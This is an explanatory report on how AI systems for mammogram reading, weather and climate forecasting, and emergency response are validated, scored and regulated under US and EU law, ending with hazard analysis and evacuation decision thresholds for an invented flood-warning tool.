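# Assurance of AI in medical diagnosis, weather and climate prediction, and emergency response

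## What assurance means and where AI is used in the three fields

Assurance of artificial intelligence (AI) means showing, with evidence others can check, that an AI system is safe and good enough for a stated use, and keeping that evidence current once the system is in service. The term began in accountancy and spread to areas such as cyber security and quality management. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of a system. A hospital that tests a system therefore also needs to share the results so that patients and regulators can check them.

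AI is already used in medical diagnosis, weather and climate prediction, and emergency response, where its errors can lead to deaths. Youn analysed 1,430 AI-enabled medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised between 1995 and 2025. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that supplies forecasts to national weather services, has run an AI forecasting system alongside its older physics-based one since July 2025 (ECMWF, 2025). Ambulance services have piloted AI on emergency calls.

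### Validation, and two meanings of verification

The developer builds a system and the deployer uses it. For AI that reads mammograms, the developer is usually a company and the deployer a screening service. ECMWF both develops and deploys its own systems. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* notes that several kinds of organisation, including the developer, can carry out assurance. They usually need to combine several techniques, and may bring the results together in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence.

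All of this depends on the intended use, which is the written statement of who uses the system, on whom or what, and for which decision. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways to use AI where two people normally read each mammogram. It can assist the readers, act as an independent reader, or sort cases into those that need one human reader and those that need two. The software might be identical in all three, but the ways it can harm someone differ, and so does the evidence a deployer should ask for.

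Validation means testing whether a system does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. The international quality standard ISO 9000, which SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)* quotes, ties validation to "a specific intended use or application", so nobody can validate a system in general. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) cites a 2019 comparison in which software classified skin lesions more accurately than clinicians did, on images like those in its training data, but performed significantly worse on images from elsewhere.

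"Verification" is more confusing because engineers and meteorologists use it to mean different things. Engineers use it to mean checking a product against its written specification. NASA distinguishes this from validation, with verification checking whether the builders made the product right and validation checking whether they made the right product. A weather model that runs on time, fills every grid cell and never produces negative rainfall could pass verification in this sense and still forecast badly.

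In meteorology, verification means comparing a forecast with what then happened. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) has an expert group on verification, the JWGFVR, whose remit runs from weather forecasts to climate projections, according to WMO's *Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*. Forecast verification is closer to what engineers call validation, but falls short of it. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide to the methods, separates the quality of a forecast (how well it matched events) from its value (whether it helped someone decide). A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season has high quality but almost no value. A forecast that puts thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots scores poorly on most standard measures, but it may be just what a forecaster needs to write a public forecast.

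### Four running examples

A **mammogram reader** takes in breast X-rays of women attending routine screening and produces a risk score, often with marks on suspicious areas. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, the AI did both, according to Lund University, and the scores ran from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9 and two read each examination scored 10.

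ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2* (2026) describes the version of its global weather model in operation since 12 May 2026. The model takes in recent snapshots of the global atmosphere from ECMWF's physics-based system and steps forward six hours at a time. Four times a day, it produces 51 slightly different forecasts for up to 15 days ahead. Forecasters at national weather services act on these forecasts, and anyone else can too, because ECMWF releases the data for free.

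ACE2, a climate model that Watt-Meyer and colleagues published in 2025, simulates the atmosphere over years and centuries. According to *GCMagicc v1* (2026), ACE2 takes in sea-surface temperatures, which the user must supply, and a single global figure for carbon dioxide. It produces temperature, wind, humidity, rain and a few other quantities every six hours. Climate scientists are the first to use output of this kind, followed by planners who must decide, for instance, how large to build a storm drain.

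One type of emergency-response software compares aerial or satellite photographs from before and after a disaster and produces a map of damaged buildings, which coordinators use to decide where to send rescue teams. Another type processes emergency calls and gives the call handler or dispatcher an alert or a priority. Preston and colleagues describe a project that adapted a platform from the company Corti, already piloted in Copenhagen, for the Welsh Ambulance Service.

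In each example a person stands between the AI's output and the action, but relying on that person for safety raises two difficulties. First, many safety-critical fields would not accept it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) observes that AI in medical imaging commonly advises a practitioner who stays responsible for the patient, whereas many other fields expect proof of safety before deployment, without counting on human intervention. Its committee wants manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before it goes into broad use. Second, few assurance projects look at the human's job. Of the 22 projects that Preston and colleagues reviewed, across fields from healthcare to mining, only the Welsh ambulance project applied a method for understanding the wider work system, meaning the people, tasks, tools, organisation and surroundings that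 the AI joins.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 of them have cancer. A tool reads every mammogram with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags. Here the tool finds 51 of the 60 cancers and misses 9. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Of the 9,940 women without cancer, the tool correctly leaves 9,443 unflagged and wrongly flags 497. It therefore flags 548 women in all, of whom 51 have cancer, or about 9%. This percentage is the positive predictive value, the figure that matters to a woman who has been flagged. Of the 9,452 women who are not flagged, only 9 have cancer, or roughly 1 in 1,050.

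Accuracy, the share of all results that are correct, is nearly useless here because a tool that flagged nobody would score 99.4%, higher than this tool's 94.9%.

Predictive value changes with how common the condition is, even when the tool stays the same. In a clinic for women with symptoms, 1,000 of every 10,000 might have cancer. If the tool's sensitivity and specificity did not change there, which they may, it would make 850 correct flags and 450 wrong ones, so 65% of flags would be right. A deployer can therefore learn very little from a predictive value calculated in another setting.

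Forecasters use the same arithmetic under other names. JWGFVR gives an invented example of a year of daily rain forecasts, with 82 hits, 23 misses, 38 false alarms and 222 correct forecasts of no rain.

| In medicine | In forecasting | Mammogram tool | Rain forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Observed frequency of the event | 0.6% | 29% |
| Sensitivity | Probability of detection, or hit rate | 85% | 78% |
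| Specificity | 1 minus the probability of false detection | 95% | 85% |
| Positive predictive value | Success ratio | 9% | 68% |

The rain forecasts have lower sensitivity and specificity than the mammogram tool, but their "yes" is right far more often because rain is common and cancer in a screened population is rare. Two forecasting terms are also easy to confuse. The "false alarm ratio" is the share of "yes" forecasts that turn out wrong, while the "false alarm rate" is the share of non-events that drew a "yes". For the mammogram tool, the ratio is 91% and the rate is 5%. Anyone who reads a false-alarm figure in a sales document should check which one it is.

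Most of these systems produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. Lowering the threshold makes the tool find more cancers but also wrongly flag more healthy women. Sensitivity quoted alone is therefore close to meaningless, since a tool can reach 100% by flagging everyone. The right threshold depends on the consequences of misses and false alarms. JWGFVR gives the example of fog at airports, where a miss is so expensive that deliberate overforecasting may be justified.

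### Calibration and average error

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a system gives and how often the predicted events happen. If a weather model is well calibrated, it rains on about 30% of the days for which the model gives a 30% chance of rain. Checking this takes many forecasts. Meteorologists call calibration "reliability", which can be confusing because engineers use that word to mean how rarely a machine breaks down.

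A well-calibrated system can still be useless. A tool that gave each of the 10,000 women a 0.6% risk of cancer would be perfectly calibrated across the group but would help nobody, because it wouldn't separate women at higher risk from those at lower risk. A tool can also rank women in almost the right order while giving probabilities that are all three times too high. Medical papers often report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case. It measures only the ranking and, as JWGFVR points out, gives no information about calibration.

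For quantities such as temperature, the basic measure is average error, which can be calculated in several ways. In JWGFVR's example, ten daily forecasts differ from the observed temperatures by +6, +2, −3, +2, +4, +3, +1, −2, −4 and −1 °C. The mean error is 0.8 °C, so the forecasts were slightly too warm on average. But positive and negative errors cancel, so a model that was 10 °C too warm one day and 10 °C too cold the next would have a mean error of zero. The mean absolute error ignores the signs and is 2.8 °C. The root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error, is 3.2 °C. Squaring gives large errors more weight, and the first day alone contributes 36 of the 100 squared degrees. This suits a user who fears large errors, but it can also reward forecasts that stay near the average and never predict extremes, which is a flaw in a model meant to warn people.

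### How soon the truth arrives

Each of these measures requires ground truth for comparison. The four examples differ so much in how quickly ground truth becomes available, and in how much of it there is, that no single method of assurance can work for all of them.

In breast screening, it can take years to learn whether a reading was correct. Women who are called back have further tests, which give an answer fairly soon. Women who are not called back have no such tests, so a missed cancer may be found only between screening rounds, as an interval cancer, or at the next round, which in the UK is three years later. Kelly and colleagues ran Google's mammogram reader on past images from 115,973 women and counted cancers over 39 months. The AI's sensitivity was 91.3% against only the 876 cancers that the original screening had detected, and 54.1% against all 2,001 cancers in the follow-up. Their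 figures imply a sensitivity of about 73% if one includes the 336 interval cancers but not those found at the next round. Sensitivity fell because more cancers were counted, while specificity was about 94% against both the shortest and the full list. The human first readers had a sensitivity of 43.7% on the full list, lower than the AI's.

Sensitivities from different studies are therefore hard to compare. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that sensitivity in the MASAI trial was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, at 98.5% specificity in both groups. Those figures describe radiologists working with or without AI, while Google's describe the AI alone. The trial's definition of an interval cancer also includes a two-year wait after a woman's last scheduled screening, which delays results.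 The trial enrolled its last participants in December 2022 and the result appeared in January 2026, by which time a developer may well be selling a newer version.

Weather forecasts can be checked within days against the weather that occurred. With four runs a day, ECMWF can collect about 360 sets of global forecasts in a single winter, and its published comparison of the new AI model with the previous version covers January to March 2026. These forecasts provide less evidence than their number suggests, because consecutive days are similar and most of them have quiet weather. JWGFVR warns that pooled scores mostly reflect the most common conditions and can hide how a system performs on severe days. Longer-range forecasts also provide fewer independent tests. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) introduces an experimental AI model for forecasts up to six weeks ahead, where skill depends largely on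 atmospheric events that occur only a few times a year. A single year of forecasts was too little to judge the model, so ECMWF excluded 2007 to 2011 from training and tested it on those years.

Nobody can check a climate projection for 2080 in time to act on it, so assurance has to rely on indirect evidence. Researchers can compare a climate model with the past, but a model that matches the past may not be accurate in a warmer world. *GCMagicc v1* records that ACE2 ran stably for 1,000 simulated years, which shows that its errors do not keep growing, but not that it would respond correctly to more carbon dioxide. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) cautions that AI weather models which feed each output back in as the next input may not work over climate timescales. It describes training the AI instead on physics-based simulations of several climates, with carbon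 dioxide at today's level, doubled and quadrupled. Developers can then test the AI against those simulations, but the simulations also come from a model, and an AI that copies its mistakes can still score well.

In emergency response, evidence about an AI tool is easier to gather for emergency calls than for building damage. Calls come in every day, and the hospital's diagnosis can soon confirm or contradict the AI's alert, provided somebody links the ambulance record to the hospital record. Software that ranks calls can therefore build up evidence much as a diagnostic tool does. Inspectors on the ground can check damage assessments, perhaps within weeks, but the bigger problem is that major disasters are rare and unlike one another. If a tool correctly grades ten thousand collapsed concrete buildings after one earthquake, that is closer to one test than to ten thousand as evidence of how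 it will perform in the next disaster, which may be a hurricane in a town of timber houses.

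## Finding the rules that apply to a system

The rules for an AI system depend mostly on its intended use. A hospital may need software that a regulator has cleared before it can look for tumours in X-rays, while nobody has to approve a very similar program that looks for collapsed roofs in aerial photographs. Four questions, asked in this order, will place most systems:

1. Does the law treat the software as a medical device?
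2. If it does, which route must the developer take to market?
3. Does the European Union's AI Act class the use as high-risk?
4. If nobody has to approve the system, what other checks are there?

The answers here cover the United States and the EU and apply to both public and private deployers. Government bodies often have additional rules to follow.

### When US law treats software as a medical device

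In the US, software is a medical device if its developer intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices but typically not AI for administrative work such as scheduling or billing, according to the think tank Bipartisan Policy Center (2025).

In 2016 Congress took some decision-support software out of the definition. FDA explains how it reads this exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 29 January 2026. The software must meet four conditions:

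- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern such as a heart trace.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient or carer.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not rely primarily on the software.

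Under the first condition, the mammogram reader is a device because it analyses an X-ray, however well it explains its output. A program that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft report with a suggested diagnosis can fall outside FDA's requirements, but a program that analyses the image to produce those findings is subject to them.

The fourth condition rules out urgent decisions, because FDA thinks a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time for a review. FDA also expects people who must act quickly to show more automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Software that estimates a patient's long-term risk of a heart attack from blood pressure and smoking history can therefore be exempt from the requirements, but software that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours is a device. The law firm Covington (2026)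 points out that FDA has still not explained where "time-critical" begins.

Emergency-call software that warns of a possible cardiac arrest would probably count as a device, because it has a diagnostic purpose and gives the call handler only seconds to decide. It may also fail the third condition, because FDA counts people as health professionals only if a state or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified them to give care, and many call handlers have no such qualification.

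The 2026 revision is more lenient than the 2022 guidance towards software that gives a single recommendation. Under the earlier guidance, developers had to offer clinicians a list of options, even where only one made sense. FDA now says that it does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington notes that FDA has not changed its interpretation of the law on this point. The software is still legally a device, and FDA could resume enforcement. FDA has also not defined "clinically appropriate" or said how it will treat newer products such as chatbots for clinicians.

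No regulator has examined the evidence for exempt software, so a hospital that buys it has more to check for itself. It can draw its questions for the developer from FDA's recommendations on the fourth condition. It can ask who the intended users and patients are, what data the developer used, whether the patients in those data resemble its own, how the software performed in clinical studies, and whether it warns the user when an input is missing.

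### Routes to the US market

The FDA sorts devices by risk into Class I (low), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Most AI devices reach the market in one of three ways.

| Route | When developers use it | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) notification | A similar device is already legally on the market | The new device is substantially equivalent to the existing one |
| De Novo request | The device is new in kind, with low or moderate risk | Safety and effectiveness, with controls suited to the risk |
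| Premarket approval | The device is high-risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical studies |

A successful De Novo request opens the 510(k) route to later products. In 2018 FDA granted one for software that detects wrist fractures. This created a Class II category, and software that reads mammograms has since entered it through 510(k) notifications. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), FDA accepts that an AI device in a 510(k) notification can be equivalent to an existing device without AI if the intended use is the same and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

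A 510(k) clearance means that FDA found the product comparable to an earlier one for a stated use. It is therefore weaker evidence than many buyers assume, because it doesn't show that the product will find more cancers in a particular clinic than the radiologists already do.

That same 2025 document is FDA's draft guidance on the whole life of an AI device, and it sets out what a developer should put in an application. The recommended contents are:

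- a description of the device, its users, its inputs and outputs, and its place in the clinical workflow
- the user interface and labelling
- a risk assessment
- the management of data for development and testing
- a description of the model and how the developer built it
- validation, including performance in subgroups of patients
- plans for monitoring performance after release
- cybersecurity
- a summary for the public, for which FDA supplies an example "model card"

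In the draft, FDA also asks developers to use "validation" in their applications only for testing against the intended use. AI developers often use the word to mean tuning a model during training, so a buyer who reads "validated on 50,000 images" in a brochure should ask which of the two the developer means.

FDA published the draft on 7 January 2025, after planning to do so in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, 2025). It is still a draft, but on 1 October 2026 FDA put the final version among its top priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026). Some of the draft's legal references are out of date because FDA replaced most of the quality rules it cites with an international standard, ISO 13485,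 in February 2026. Like all FDA guidance, the final version will not bind anyone, and developers may take another approach if it satisfies the law. For now the draft is most useful as a guide to what FDA's reviewers are likely to ask.

### The proposed framework for generative AI devices

Generative AI is harder to fit into these routes. It accepts open-ended input and can answer similar questions differently, so a developer cannot list every input with its correct output. On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which proposes rating each function's risk on two axes.

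The first axis is how directive or autonomous the function is. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes four positions. The least directive functions only give information, such as a score for the risk of heart disease. The next kind directs an action, for example with a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care. The third kind takes actions, such as assigning a diagnosis or prescribing a drug, under a health professional's supervision, and the fourth does so alone.

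The second axis is how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it. Suppose two systems have the same level of supervision, but one prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection and the other orders clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke. The stroke system is riskier because clot-dissolving drugs can cause fatal bleeding.

Developers could not lower a rating just by softening the language. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that FDA sees directiveness as a continuum. An output becomes more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "should", and adding "talk to your doctor" may make no difference. A chatbot can begin with general information and drift into instructions, so a developer would have to rate whole conversations. FDA is also considering a higher rating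 on the harm axis for laboratory tests and measurements, because users often cannot tell whether a result is right.

The scheme resembles ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, makes this comparison because harm becomes more probable as oversight decreases. The match is only partial, because autonomy affects whether anybody catches an error but not how often the system makes one. An autonomous system that is almost always right could harm fewer people than an inaccurate advisory system whose users have stopped checking it.

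A developer cannot yet use the two axes to look up its duties. FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for applications. It also leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists other unanswered questions: which generative functions are devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, and how the grid relates to Classes I to III. FDA also raises the idea of a competence assessment modelled on the training of doctors, and of confidential files in which companies that build general-purpose models could give FDA details of them. The developer of the finished device would remain responsible for its safety.

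FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes in principle. But in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it objects that the line between informing and directing is unclear, so two companies could rate similar products differently. It wants worked examples from several areas of medicine. It also fears that a small change in rating could greatly increase requirements, which would lead developers to design products that fall just below the threshold. It opposes any presumption that a tool for patients is riskier than a tool for clinicians. Its preferred test is what happens between the output and the clinical action, including whether a qualified person reviews the output.

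*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the companies are best placed to evaluate their own tools. This is hard to reconcile with the Chamber's test. If review by a clinician gives a product a lower rating, the developer has less to prove, and more depends on a clinician who may lack the time and information to catch an error. The Chamber's point about tools for patients is reasonable, since a list of questions to take to an appointment is much less dangerous than advice to change a dose today. But FDA would need evidence that the reviewer catches errors before giving credit for the review.

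Formal rules may take a while. According to Covington, FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance followed years later. This time, FDA has at least put draft guidance on generative AI on its list for the fiscal year ending in September 2027.

### When EU law classes a system as high-risk

In the EU, AI for diagnosis comes under two sets of law. The first is device law, which consists of the Medical Device Regulation and a separate regulation for laboratory tests. Device classes run from I through IIa and IIb to III, rising with the harm that a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls into Class IIa or above. Devices in these classes must be assessed before they go on sale by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority.

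The second is the AI Act, which reaches high-risk status by two paths. One covers AI that is itself a product under certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, where those laws require an outside assessment. A mammogram reader meets this test. The other path is a list of uses in Annex III of the Act, and it includes three from emergency response:

- evaluating and classifying emergency calls
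- dispatching police, fire or medical services, or setting priorities for dispatch
- triaging patients in emergency healthcare

Weather forecasting, climate modelling and damage mapping are not on the list, but some uses of them could fall under one of its entries. For example, a system that cuts the power to electricity lines when it forecasts high winds might count as a safety component in the electricity supply, which is on the list.

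Damage mapping is a borderline case. A map that only marks collapsed buildings probably falls outside the list, even if coordinators later use it to decide where to send teams. If the software ranks sites and the developer intends the ranking to set the order of dispatch, it looks much more like a listed use. The Act has an exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk because they do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Software that transcribes emergency calls might qualify, but software that prioritizes them probably would not. A developer that relies on the exception must document its reasons. As of July 2026, the European Commission had issued draft guidelines on classifying systems, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, but these could change.

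Deployers need to watch the intended use too. If a fire service takes software that was not high-risk and puts it to a listed use, the Act treats the fire service as the system's "provider", its word for the developer. The service then takes on the developer's duties, for a product whose inner workings it may know little about. (American health policy uses "provider" for hospitals and doctors, so the word needs care.)

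The developer of a high-risk system must:

- manage risks throughout the system's life
- use suitable data for training and testing
- keep technical documentation and a quality management system
- build in automatic logging
- give deployers instructions that include the system's limits
- design the system so that people can oversee it
- reach appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
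- complete a conformity assessment, which is a formal check against these requirements

Deployers have fewer duties. They must follow the instructions, give oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs.

The conformity assessment for a medical device follows the procedures of device law and involves a notified body. For emergency-call and dispatch software that is not a device, the developer carries out the assessment itself. An ambulance service buying such software therefore cannot assume that anyone outside the developer has examined it, and should ask to see the evidence.

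None of these requirements applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL sets out the old and new dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
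|---|---|---|
| Uses on the Annex III list, including emergency calls, dispatch and triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU product law, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Some systems fall into both rows, such as triage software that is also a medical device. Their developers would be wise to plan for the earlier date. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those that public authorities use must comply by a later deadline.

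How the Act applies to medical devices may change again. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of device law that would move the device regulations to a different section of the Act's first annex, as Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains. The high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to devices automatically, and the Commission would have to adopt further legislation to bring in specific ones. The trade association MedTech Europe reports that the European Parliament wanted a single set of rules for devices during the Omnibus negotiations, but the Council, which represents national governments, successfully insisted on keeping both sets. Machinery did get an exemption from direct application of the Act, according to an analysis on Mondaq.

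Parliament and the Council must both agree to the proposal before it becomes law. Until they do, a company that makes a mammogram reader has to prepare for duties in August 2028 that might never apply to it. Much of that work would be worth doing anyway, since device law also requires risk management and clinical evidence. The change would help makers of emergency triage software less, because that software is on the Annex III list regardless of device law.

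### What stands in for approval in weather and climate

Neither the US nor the EU requires anyone to approve a weather or climate model before forecasters use it. ECMWF could decide on its own to put its AI model into service, and a company can publish forecasts from a model that no outsider has tested.

The nearest thing to a rulebook is WMO's *Manual on the WMO Integrated Processing and Prediction System*, which is part of the organisation's technical regulations. It designates centres that supply forecasts to other countries, including ECMWF, and sets out what they must produce, document and score. Member countries must follow the regulations' standard practices if they can, but are only encouraged to follow the recommended ones. Countries that cannot follow a standard practice are supposed to notify WMO, but WMO has no power to take a model out of service. The obligations apply to countries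 and their designated centres, not to private companies that sell forecasts.

The manual does provide a common way to score forecasts from global models. It specifies the variables, regions, grid and measures, and the centres send their results to a lead centre that publishes them together. This makes it hard for a centre to choose only the comparisons that favour its model. But the standard scores mostly describe quantities such as pressure, wind and temperature averaged over very large areas. A national weather service concerned about flash floods in narrow valleys will learn little about them from these scores and has to do its own tests.

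Where governments require permission to issue weather forecasts, they approve the forecaster rather than the AI model. Japan's Meteorological Service Act requires businesses that issue forecasts to get permission from the national weather agency. In the EU, organisations that provide weather services to aviation need a certificate. An inspector may well ask how the organisation checks its forecasts.

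Climate models have no official scores of this kind for future decades, because there are no observations to compare them with yet. Scientists rely on peer review and on the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, in which modelling groups volunteer to run the same experiments and share the results. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses the published research but does not license models. Peer review is a weaker check than planners may think. Reviewers judge whether a paper's methods support its conclusions, and they rarely run the model themselves. They also judge the model for the paper's purpose, so a favourable review of its global temperatures is not evidence that a city can use its rainfall to size a storm drain. The drain may well need approval under local design standards, which often specify the rainfall figures engineers must use. In practice, that approval may be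 the only point at which an official examines the climate model's output.

### The four examples classified

Emergency response has two rows because the answers differ for its two kinds of software. "No approval" in the US column refers to federal law.

| Example | United States | European Union | Outside check before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram reader | Medical device, usually Class II through a 510(k) | Medical device; high-risk under the AI Act from 2 August 2028 unless device law changes | FDA in the US, a notified body in the EU |
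| ECMWF's AI weather model | No approval | Not on the high-risk list | None required; WMO rules on scoring and documentation apply to ECMWF |
| ACE2 climate model | No approval | Not on the high-risk list | None required; peer review of published work |
| Emergency-call software | Probably a medical device if it flags a condition such as cardiac arrest; otherwise no approval | High-risk from 2 December 2027; may also be a medical device | FDA or a notified body if it is a device; otherwise none required |
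| Damage-mapping software | No approval | Probably high-risk only if its intended use is to set dispatch priorities | None required |

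## Writing the safety argument and setting pass marks

Regulators approve only some of these systems, but someone has to decide how well each one must perform. For most weather, climate and disaster software, the deployer decides. The natural order is to write the intended use, list the hazards and their causes, choose a comparator, set acceptable error rates, and state what evidence would show that the system meets them. A team should finish all five steps before it sees any test results, because it is tempting to set a pass mark just below a known score.

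In this invented example, a county is considering buying an AI flood-warning tool. Every hour, the tool uses river gauges and rainfall forecasts to estimate the probability that the river will flood Riverside, a low-lying district, within 12 hours. Its intended use is to help the duty emergency manager decide whether to evacuate Riverside because of flooding from the river. This excludes flooding from blocked drains, other districts, and decisions about closing single roads. It also makes the manager responsible for the evacuation decision, so the county will have to show that the manager can make it.

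### Hazards and their causes

A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, define it. One long-established way to find hazards is HAZOP, in which a team takes each output of a system and asks what would happen if it were late, wrong or absent. For the flood tool, the first pass might look like this:

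| The probability is | Possible cause | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | The storm is heavier than any in the training data | Nobody evacuates and the district floods |
| Too high | A faulty gauge reads a metre above the true level | A needless evacuation, and fewer people leave next time |
| Late | The rainfall forecast arrives behind schedule | The evacuation starts when roads are already under water |
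| Absent | The flood washes away the gauge | The manager takes silence for good news |

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding prompts for AI, such as whether an output "is biased". For example, the tool might be less accurate for the end of the district furthest from a gauge.

HAZOP is less good at finding harm that occurs when every part works as designed. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, looks more widely at who controls what, and with what information. For example, the tool might correctly give a probability of 15% but send it at night to an inbox that nobody reads until morning. Or the manager might see 15% and conclude that the river will probably be fine. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a team that applied STPA to a machine-learning system for monitoring prescription drugs and found unrecognised hazards in its surroundings. They also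 warn that hazard analysis is inexact and that each fix can bring new hazards. If the county installs a second gauge, for example, someone has to decide what to do when the two disagree.

Each hazard should lead to a testable requirement. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a satellite that detects wildfires and alerts emergency services. Its two main hazards are missing a fire and sending crews to a fire that does not exist. To reduce the risk of missing a fire, the system must locate each fire to within 200 metres, raise the alert within three hours of its start, and detect 95% of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures. To limit false alerts, it must raise no more of them than the current service, which averages 52 a month.

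The 95% target applies only to fires that the instrument captures. A fire under thick cloud may not count, so the system could meet the target while the emergency services still miss many fires.

### Choosing the comparator

An AI tool is usually compared with current practice. Perfection is too strict a standard because it would exclude tools that save lives, while nearly any tool would pass if it were compared with having no warning system. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) lists an existing system as one source of acceptance criteria, alongside existing safety standards and the views of experts and users.

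Current practice can be hard to define. Hawkins and colleagues describe a test in which eight specialists and an AI model sorted the same retinal patients by urgency. The model classed urgent cases as routine 13 times, and one of the specialists did so 20 times. Human performance varies, so a developer that chooses which person to compare its model with can usually find one the model outperforms. The model should be compared with whatever the deployer would otherwise use. In breast screening that is normally two readers and a way of settling their disagreements, rather than one radiologist, and for the county it is a duty manager with a river gauge, the national forecast and a telephone.

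Each hazard needs its own pass mark, because an overall score can improve while the most dangerous error becomes more common. Habli and colleagues describe an AI model that recommended doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. Sudden changes in dose can harm these patients. The model recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. After the developers added a penalty for such changes and retrained the model, the rate fell to 8%, which would still fail a pass mark of "no worse than clinicians" on that hazard.

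### When to act on an uncertain warning

The flood tool gives a probability, but the manager has to evacuate or not. Evacuating costs an amount C whether or not the flood comes. Staying costs nothing if the river stays within its banks and L if it floods, where L is the avoidable loss, meaning the part of the damage that an evacuation would prevent. If the probability of a flood is p, the expected cost of staying is p × L. Evacuating is therefore cheaper on average when p × L is greater than C, or

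p > C / L.

If an evacuation costs $2 million and would avoid $20 million of loss, the threshold probability is 10%. At a probability of 30%, staying has an expected cost of $6 million, so the manager should evacuate. At 5%, the expected cost is $1 million, so people should stay. L excludes houses that the water will ruin whether or not people evacuate.

A 10% threshold for evacuation can be right, though it strikes many people as low. If a manager evacuates whenever the probability is exactly 10%, nine out of ten evacuations will turn out to be unnecessary. Each is still the right decision if the harm an evacuation prevents when disaster strikes is at least ten times the burden of evacuating. Any threshold implies such a ratio, even if nobody has written it down. A screening service that recalls every woman with a cancer risk above 2% is treating the avoidable harm of a missed cancer as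 50 times the burden of a recall.

The rule has no term for trust. If people who evacuate for a false alarm are slower to leave next time, each false alarm has a further cost, F. Evacuating then costs C + (1 − p) × F on average, and the threshold rises to (C + F) / (L + F). The threshold is about 14% if F is $1 million and about 18% if F is $2 million. Nobody knows F precisely. A missed flood also damages trust, which pushes the threshold back down.

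The rule has other gaps. It adds up dollars regardless of whose they are, although an evacuation may cost hourly workers their wages while most of the savings go to property owners. It requires a dollar value for deaths, including any that the evacuation causes, for example among patients moved from a nursing home. It leaves out the option of waiting for the next forecast, which may be better when the manager has hours to spare. It also depends on the tool being well calibrated. If the river floods only 3% of the time when the tool gives a 10% chance, the county will evacuate far too often.

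### How much testing a claim needs

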